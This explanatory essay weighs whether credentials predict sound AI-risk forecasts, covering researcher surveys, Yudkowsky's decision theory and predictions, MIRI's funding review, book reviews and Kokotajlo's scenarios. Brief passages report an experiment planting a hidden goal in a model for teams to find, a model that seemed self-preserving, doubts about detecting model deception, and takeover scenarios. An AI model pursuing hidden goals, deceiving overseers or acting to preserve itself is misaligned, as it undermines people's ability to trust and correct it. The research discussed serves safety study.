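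Critics have long suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by its lead author, Katja Grace, answers this well. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. But the survey is weaker as a forecast because it includes people who have barely considered the question. Grace thinks the answers are useful mainly for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and sees little reason to consider them highly reliable.

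Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

In a larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided asking for probabilities. They analysed answers from 4,260 researchers, 71% of them with PhDs, surveyed in summer 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% of the researchers named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer, malicious use, got just under 11%. The team report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people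 they invited, compared with 15% for Grace's survey.

The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues compared answers by gender, employer and several attitudes, but not by degree, so their paper doesn't show whether researchers with doctorates judge the risk differently from those without.

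Opinion may have shifted since. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. But someone could favour that because of job losses or cyberattacks, without expecting extinction.

Even specialists in AI risk may not be good at estimating it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 of them, warns that they are "not forecasters with a track record of accurate predictions" and that people who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than most.

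### The same prize and different answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. All three have doctorates, and LeCun worked under Hinton early in his career. Hinton has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio as saying in 2023 that there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". LeCun has said that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid.

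A reader can't tell from their credentials which of them is right. Counting two against one doesn't help much either, because, as Goldman points out, a second opinion adds little unless it was reached independently. Their reasons are more useful. Hinton argues that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. LeCun replies that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will choose AI systems' goals. Neither argument follows from the research that won the prize.

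Figures like these are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 46% for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with a doctorate from Berkeley. In the 2023 post that number comes from, he was estimating the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He also gave 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for most humans dying in that period. A list that calls all such numbers the probability of doom can make two people seem to disagree when they were answering different questions.

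Christiano now works at Anthropic. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that leading researchers had backed Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

### What Olah and Nanda say about the risk

Olah and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, so Olah has taken the subject seriously for at least a decade. But when Wiblin asked him to describe the alignment problem in a 2021 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said he didn't have a "very confident take on safety". He had often found in retrospect that he was wrong or had been thinking about things the wrong way. He thought theorising about the problem in advance could easily lead people astray,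 and preferred to study how real systems might be unsafe.

Many self-taught risk writers do nearly the opposite, reasoning from general principles about systems that nobody has built yet. Olah could be wrong to distrust this method, but his standing in interpretability can't support confident forecasts that others made by using it.

In his remarks on *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), Olah also said that people who think matters of AI are best left to computer scientists like himself "are mistaken". He was speaking at the Vatican in May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented this encyclical about AI, a formal letter on Church teaching. Olah said that every leading laboratory, including Anthropic, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and that it needs informed critics who don't share them. He has such an incentive himself. Quiroz-Gutierrez put his wealth at just under $8 billion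 after Anthropic's value rose.

Olah therefore gives no support to anyone who wants to dismiss self-taught writers for not being computer scientists. But his call for more people to take part doesn't mean that every participant's forecast is sound. He asked the Church to consider three subjects, none of which was extinction: how the world's poor will share in the gains from AI, what a good human life will look like alongside it, and what AI models are.

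Nanda is similarly cautious. When Wiblin asked him in an 80,000 Hours interview how interpretability might help the world get through the arrival of very powerful AI, Nanda began by saying that "predicting the future is pretty hard". The argument he finds most convincing is simply that people are probably safer if they understand something that could be dangerous. He also said that real examples of problems safety researchers had predicted were starting to appear. He doubts that interpretability, or anything else, can guarantee that a model isn't deceiving people, and compares this to guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you. But he doesn't think the situation is "completely doomed", because each generation of systems that people can trust might help them check the next.

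So neither man can be quoted in support of near-certain extinction, and neither thinks the danger is imaginary.

### Which premises technical work can test

Defenders of researchers without degrees have a good reply to the charge that forecasting catastrophe is outside these researchers' expertise. Such a forecast rests on several premises, and people who build or study models know more than most about some of them. A common version of the argument has four premises, each of which assumes the ones before it.

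| Premise | How much technical work bears on it |
|---|---|
| Companies build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything | Partly, though money and regulation matter too |
| Training gives it goals its makers didn't intend, and they fail to correct them | A great deal |
| It could gain enough power to defeat human resistance | A little, by measuring skills such as hacking |
| Nobody stops it in time | Hardly at all |

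Researchers have begun to test the second premise. Nanda described an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a hidden goal into a language model and asked several teams to find it. Most did, and one team that could use a sparse autoencoder worked so quickly that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the West Coast started work. This is evidence that people can sometimes detect a hidden goal, but it doesn't show how often training produces one by accident or whether a more capable model could hide it better.

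Technical work can also make a result less frightening. Nanda's team investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and found that it was just very confused. Someone who had only read about the model's behaviour could easily have taken it as proof of a survival instinct.

An invented example shows how far progress on one premise can take a forecaster. Suppose you think the probability of each premise could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The probability of catastrophe by this route is the four multiplied together, so it lies between

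0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%

and

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%

If research established that the second premise has a probability of exactly 50%, the range would narrow only to between 0.4% and 26%, because the other three premises would be as uncertain as before. Even proof that training always goes wrong would leave the range between 0.8% and 51%. But if research showed that the second premise has a probability of 1%, the overall probability could be no higher than about 0.5%.

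Interpretability researchers are therefore better placed to rule out this kind of catastrophe than to show that it will happen. They couldn't rule out every kind of catastrophe, because people might still use an obedient AI to do terrible harm.

The remaining premises depend on different knowledge. To judge whether a company would switch off a profitable system because of an ambiguous warning, or whether rival governments would agree to stop, someone needs to understand how companies behave under pressure and how diplomacy works. Historians of nuclear weapons, economists and former officials may know more about these subjects than anyone who has trained a model, but many of them know little about the second premise.

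## What have self-taught AI risk writers produced, and how has it been judged?

Defenders of self-taught writers ask critics to judge the work instead of the schooling, and Yudkowsky has produced enough work for them to do so. Philosophers have assessed his decision theory, a large funder has paid experts to read his institute's papers, reviewers have examined his book premise by premise, and enough time has passed to check several of his predictions.

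### A theory of rational choice

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky regards decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, as his main area of research. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a replacement for the field's two standard theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should pick the act that causes the best outcome. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should pick the act that would be the best news if she learned she had done it.

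The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box, and may take both or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing if she didn't. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the million is already there or it isn't, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. But people who reason like this usually find the closed box empty. On average they get

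0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

while people who follow EDT and take only the closed box get

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

EDT does worse in another case, where smoking doesn't cause cancer but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent who follows EDT won't smoke, even if she would enjoy it, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Abstaining can't remove the lesion, so she gives up the pleasure for nothing.

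Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to get both cases right. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. In the first case, the predictor has a good model of that procedure, so its prediction will nearly always match her choice, much as two working calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. She therefore takes one box. She smokes in the second case because the lesion contains no model of her procedure.

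Under FDT, she should also cooperate with an exact psychological twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes, averages $11,000 | Smokes | Defects, gets $1,000 |
| EDT | Takes one box, averages $990,000 | Abstains | Cooperates, gets $1,000,000 |
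| FDT | Takes one box, averages $990,000 | Smokes | Cooperates, gets $1,000,000 |

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and thinks its theory, FDT, is wrong. His main example is blackmail. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret whose exposure would cost you $50,000. Blackmailers judge character well enough to target 90% of the people who would pay and only 1% of those who would refuse. People who would pay lose $900 on average, and people who would refuse lose $500. Under FDT, you should therefore refuse, even if you are the one in a hundred who gets blackmailed anyway and refusing will now cost you $50,000. Schwarz calls such advice "insane", because you can no longer avoid the blackmail. He admits that he can't prove this from premises that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept.

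He also doubts that FDT agents do better overall. An agent who follows CDT but cares as much about her twin's money as her own would also cooperate, and a proud CDT agent would refuse blackmail. FDT agents would do worse in a world that punished people for using FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated this last point. They consider a problem unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for how they decide, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to what they will choose.

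Schwarz's technical objection is harder to answer. An agent using FDT has to consider what would happen if a fixed mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't give, which is like considering what would happen if 2 + 2 were 5. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. The paper gives no rule for working out the probabilities in such cases, and its authors treat this as the theory's main open question.

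Schwarz had recommended letting the authors resubmit after major revisions, but the journal rejected the paper, which had already been through one round. He thought it made a significant point but was unclear, made several mistakes about the rival theories, and failed to mention similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. Critics found the same failure to mention similar work in interpretability, and here a referee caught it. The online version does credit a later work by Gauthier. Schwarz wrote that the journal had not rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders, and that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions. A commenter on *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* called Schwarz's verdict an exceptional achievement for people with no formal training in philosophy, and said they had never heard of a non-academic publishing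 in a top philosophy journal without an academic co-author.

Soares later published the theory with an academic co-author in the Journal of Philosophy, one of the field's leading journals. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents FDT along with new counterexamples to both standard theories. The title comes from an old puzzle. Death, who predicts people's movements well, will wait for you tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, wherever he expects you to be. The surer you are that you will stay in Damascus, the better Aleppo looks, and vice versa, so CDT never settles on an answer. Under FDT, you should stay home in Damascus and save the cost of the trip, because Death will probably predict you correctly either way.

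Yudkowsky is not an author of that paper, and its publication didn't persuade most decision theorists. The philosopher William MacAskill had written in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in Yudkowsky's community took FDT very seriously but academic decision theorists did not. A later forum post, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, describes the debate as an impasse. FDT is a serious contribution that most specialists reject, as are many theories by philosophy professors.

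### A funder tests the institute's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, set out to judge the quality of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Few people had the background to assess it, so the funder organised an unusually thorough review. MIRI picked five of its best recent results, mostly about how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah) reviewed the papers. One of the funder's staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

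The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting a proof-checking program to reason about itself, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time. Their view fits Olah's account of how much he learned from Michael Nielsen, and it suggests that MIRI lacked supervision rather than credentials. Olah had no degree, but Open Philanthropy trusted him to judge the work.

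The review is a better test of MIRI than of Yudkowsky, who is not an author of any of the four written papers. At the funder's request, the selection favoured newer staff, some of whom had doctorates, including Scott Garrabrant, an author of two of the papers. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence that the work was poor.

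The advisers also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. *MIRI update and fundraising case* describes MIRI as pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without methods more principled than today's machine learning. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, so the advisers' doubts about relevance look well founded.

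Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, less than the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It wasn't sure of its verdict, it wanted more people working on risks from AI, and it credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention. Part of the grant covered staff time the review had taken. Open Philanthropy's reservations included MIRI's lack of hands-on machine learning experience and a communication style that had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

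A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that the main reason was a very positive review of one of the five results, logical induction, by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field. Logical induction assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It treats these probabilities as market prices and looks for prices that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could exploit for unlimited profit.

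Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had by then funded several other groups. After weighing its advisers' opinions, it was still sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but it now thought there was a real chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. It had found MIRI's output too hard to judge directly, and one review changed its mind largely because of the reviewer's reputation.

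### What reviewers disputed in the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the fullest recent statement of Yudkowsky's argument for general readers. Reviewers who know the subject have mostly criticized the same omission. Collier complains that the book barely mentions fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it. Without such a jump, people could learn from weaker systems and correct their mistakes before those mistakes became fatal. Yudkowsky answered that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagrees, because the book insists that humanity will get only one attempt at making a superhuman AI safe.

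Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes a similar criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book's online supplement that an AI too weak to kill everyone is no guide to one that could. Kraus replies that they never explain why the change would be so abrupt. If each generation of AI is only slightly stronger than the last, people could use each one to help make the next one safe.

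The book compares training an AI to evolution. Evolution favoured people who had children, yet people invented contraception and sweeteners, so training may also produce goals nobody intended. Transformer's review calls the analogy elegant, and Kraus answers that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, run tests and make changes. Collier objects that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion about AI's alien values in 2006, when he assumed people would write AI by hand, yet the book now offers the fact that companies grow AI through training as evidence for it. If the conclusion holds however people build AI, the method of building it can't be strong evidence.

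Kraus also found the book's fictional scenario hard to believe. In it, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, with the help of AI. By then the leading companies were testing their models for dangerous behaviour and the European Union had an AI law, so there were more precautions than the story assumed, whether or not they are adequate.

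Sympathetic reviewers also found gaps in the book's argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superhuman AI with its own long-term goals could defeat humanity, and compares people's plans for containing one to small children's plans for tricking their parents. But the reviewer thinks the book barely argues for one of its most important premises, that nobody could build a superhuman AI that simply answers questions and has no long-term goals. The reviewer still wants the government to forbid companies from building superintelligence. Transformer's *Book Review* also agrees with much of the warning, but asks why an AI with strange goals would have to exterminate people when people have let monkeys survive. A commenter replied that more than half of primate species are endangered, mostly as a side effect of human activity.

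None of these reviewers relies on Yudkowsky's lack of a degree. The Argument says outright that the book's merit does not depend on its author. Ball (2025) comes closest to objecting to the writers' qualifications in *The end is nigh*, a hostile review in the Spectator, where he notes that Yudkowsky and Soares often admit to stepping outside their expertise but still make huge, confident recommendations. They want nuclear powers to threaten military strikes on countries that carry out forbidden AI research, and Ball thinks this could start a nuclear war.

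Some supporters have strong credentials. Bruce Schneier, a leading expert on computer security, wrote in an endorsement on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that sceptics and believers alike need to understand the argument. Schneier praises the argument's importance but doesn't say that it is correct. Press coverage can also imply credentials that a writer doesn't have. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* introduces Yudkowsky as a "philosopher and computer scientist", which many readers would take to mean that he had studied at least one of those subjects at university.

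### Yudkowsky's predictions

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* in 2022, after Yudkowsky declared that humanity was almost certain to fail and could only "die with dignity". Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's record gave people no reason to trust his estimate more than those of other informed people. The essay lists these examples:

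- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought that people would almost certainly misuse it, with extinction the likely result unless superhuman AI came first.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a small group having a few deep insights and building, with little computing power, an AI that rapidly improved itself.
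- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thinks still had important gaps.
- In the mid-2010s he relied on theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave, and other researchers later argued that the theorems imply little or nothing about this.

The first two predictions were plainly wrong. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) says Yudkowsky claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. That is slightly unfair, because he gave that date for the technology's arrival, but he still confidently predicted likely catastrophe from a technology that didn't arrive. The review adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

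The third has also held up poorly, since progress has depended on enormous amounts of data and computing power, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. Hanson made mistakes too, such as praising Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Collier adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, and that he doubted neural networks for years, which he has admitted was a mistake.

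Garfinkel called the list cherry-picked and said a full review would be kinder to Yudkowsky. In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he conceded that the essay hadn't done enough to support its main claim about deference, and said he might drop the example about rational choice. He stood by his view that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. He rejected the defence that the nanotechnology forecast was like anyone's silly school essay, because few people that age found an organisation to deal with a danger they predicted. He also thought some people dismiss Yudkowsky too readily because he lacks traditional credentials.

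The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the best-developed reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident but thought that a mixed record comes with having original ideas, since people who never make bold claims have no failed ones to count against them. Ngo would correct Yudkowsky's probabilities for overconfidence but still give a lot of weight to his general picture of the problem, which many researchers came to share.

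Garfinkel answered that having an idea first doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate, gave an example of why the exact probability matters. Somebody who thinks AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone should expect work to prevent extinction from pandemics to matter in only one future in 10,000, while for somebody who puts the risk at 50%, it could matter in half of them. A funder who adopted the first estimate could stop funding pandemic work altogether.

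Judging by this exchange, Yudkowsky is worth reading, but his claims need checking. Garfinkel's evidence for checking them comes entirely from Yudkowsky's forecasts and arguments, and it would count equally against a professor with the same record.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did better in a public disagreement with Christiano, who once competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%, according to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of a prediction market about the bet. Christiano's first estimates were much lower, but he raised them after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

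*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that in July 2025 systems from the two companies each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems and scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the company's system worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google worked with the organisers, while OpenAI ran its own test. Christiano had said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, so the result seems to meet his terms.

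The two had agreed to keep score in bits. When an event happens, each forecaster's credibility should change in proportion to the probability they gave it. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano took Yudkowsky's figure as 16% exactly, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

which means that an observer who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned

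log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) = 0.13 bits

or about 1.1 times the weight. The rewards differ so much because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. A forecaster who had said 50% would have beaten Yudkowsky by another 1.6 bits. But his 16% was also higher than the median forecasts of both the specialists and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

Christiano thought it would be reasonable to change one's mind by less than the formula suggests, because neither of them had studied the question carefully. He had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%, and both companies' systems failed on the sixth problem, the hardest by his definition. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that models already on sale had done fairly well on the same problems, so the result was a smaller advance than it seemed.

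The bet covered only the speed of AI progress. Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for other disagreements that events would settle, including some where Yudkowsky could make a really surprising prediction. Christiano said they found no clear ones that would resolve "before the end of days".

### Gwern and Kokotajlo

Other self-taught writers have better records on AI progress. Gwern writes under a pseudonym, so readers can't check Gwern's education and have to judge the essays by their content. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after OpenAI released GPT-3, Gwern argued that simply training larger networks on more data would keep producing new abilities, because predicting text well eventually requires learning the skills that went into writing it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and many researchers expected the gains from size to run out.

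Gwern was drawing on other people's measurements. Earlier that year Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

Making a model ten times as large therefore cuts its loss by about 16%, as long as it has enough data. The formula doesn't predict what the model will be able to do with that lower loss. Gwern correctly argued in public that larger models would have impressive abilities and that the trend would continue. Within three years, the leading companies were all competing to train larger models. Much of the later progress also came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer.

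Daniel Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD, so he had plenty of formal education, but not in machine learning. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. He later worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he lost confidence that it would act responsibly. In April 2025, he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kills nearly everyone.

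| Forecast | Made by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nanotechnology by 2010 | Yudkowsky, 1999 | Wrong |
| His own team builds superhuman AI, probably by 2010 | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Wrong |
| At least a 16% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky, 2021 | It happened |
| Larger models keep gaining abilities | Gwern, 2020 | Right |
| Popular but erratic chatbots, then useful AI assistants by 2026 | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Right |
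| Training runs costing over $100 million, and limits on chip exports | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Right |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025 | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Too late: Meta's Cicero was in the top tenth of an online league in 2022 |
| Rival censorship and propaganda systems split the internet into separate territories | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Mostly wrong |
| China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 | *AI 2027*, 2025 | Little sign of it |
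| AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 | *AI 2027*, 2025 | Not yet due |

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is impressive because it was specific and he wrote it when few people expected the developments it described so soon. But people know about it because its predictions held up well. Many others posted guesses about AI in 2021, and one of them was likely to look prescient by luck alone, though probably not on so many separate points.

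*AI 2027* is a fairer test, because readers had singled out Kokotajlo as a good forecaster before they knew how it would turn out. So far, its predictions about companies using AI to write code and speed up their own research have held up well, but its account of Chinese politics has not. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do nearly everything people can was 2028, so he shouldn't lose much credit if 2027 passes without it. Human extinction happens in only one of the scenario's endings, around 2030.
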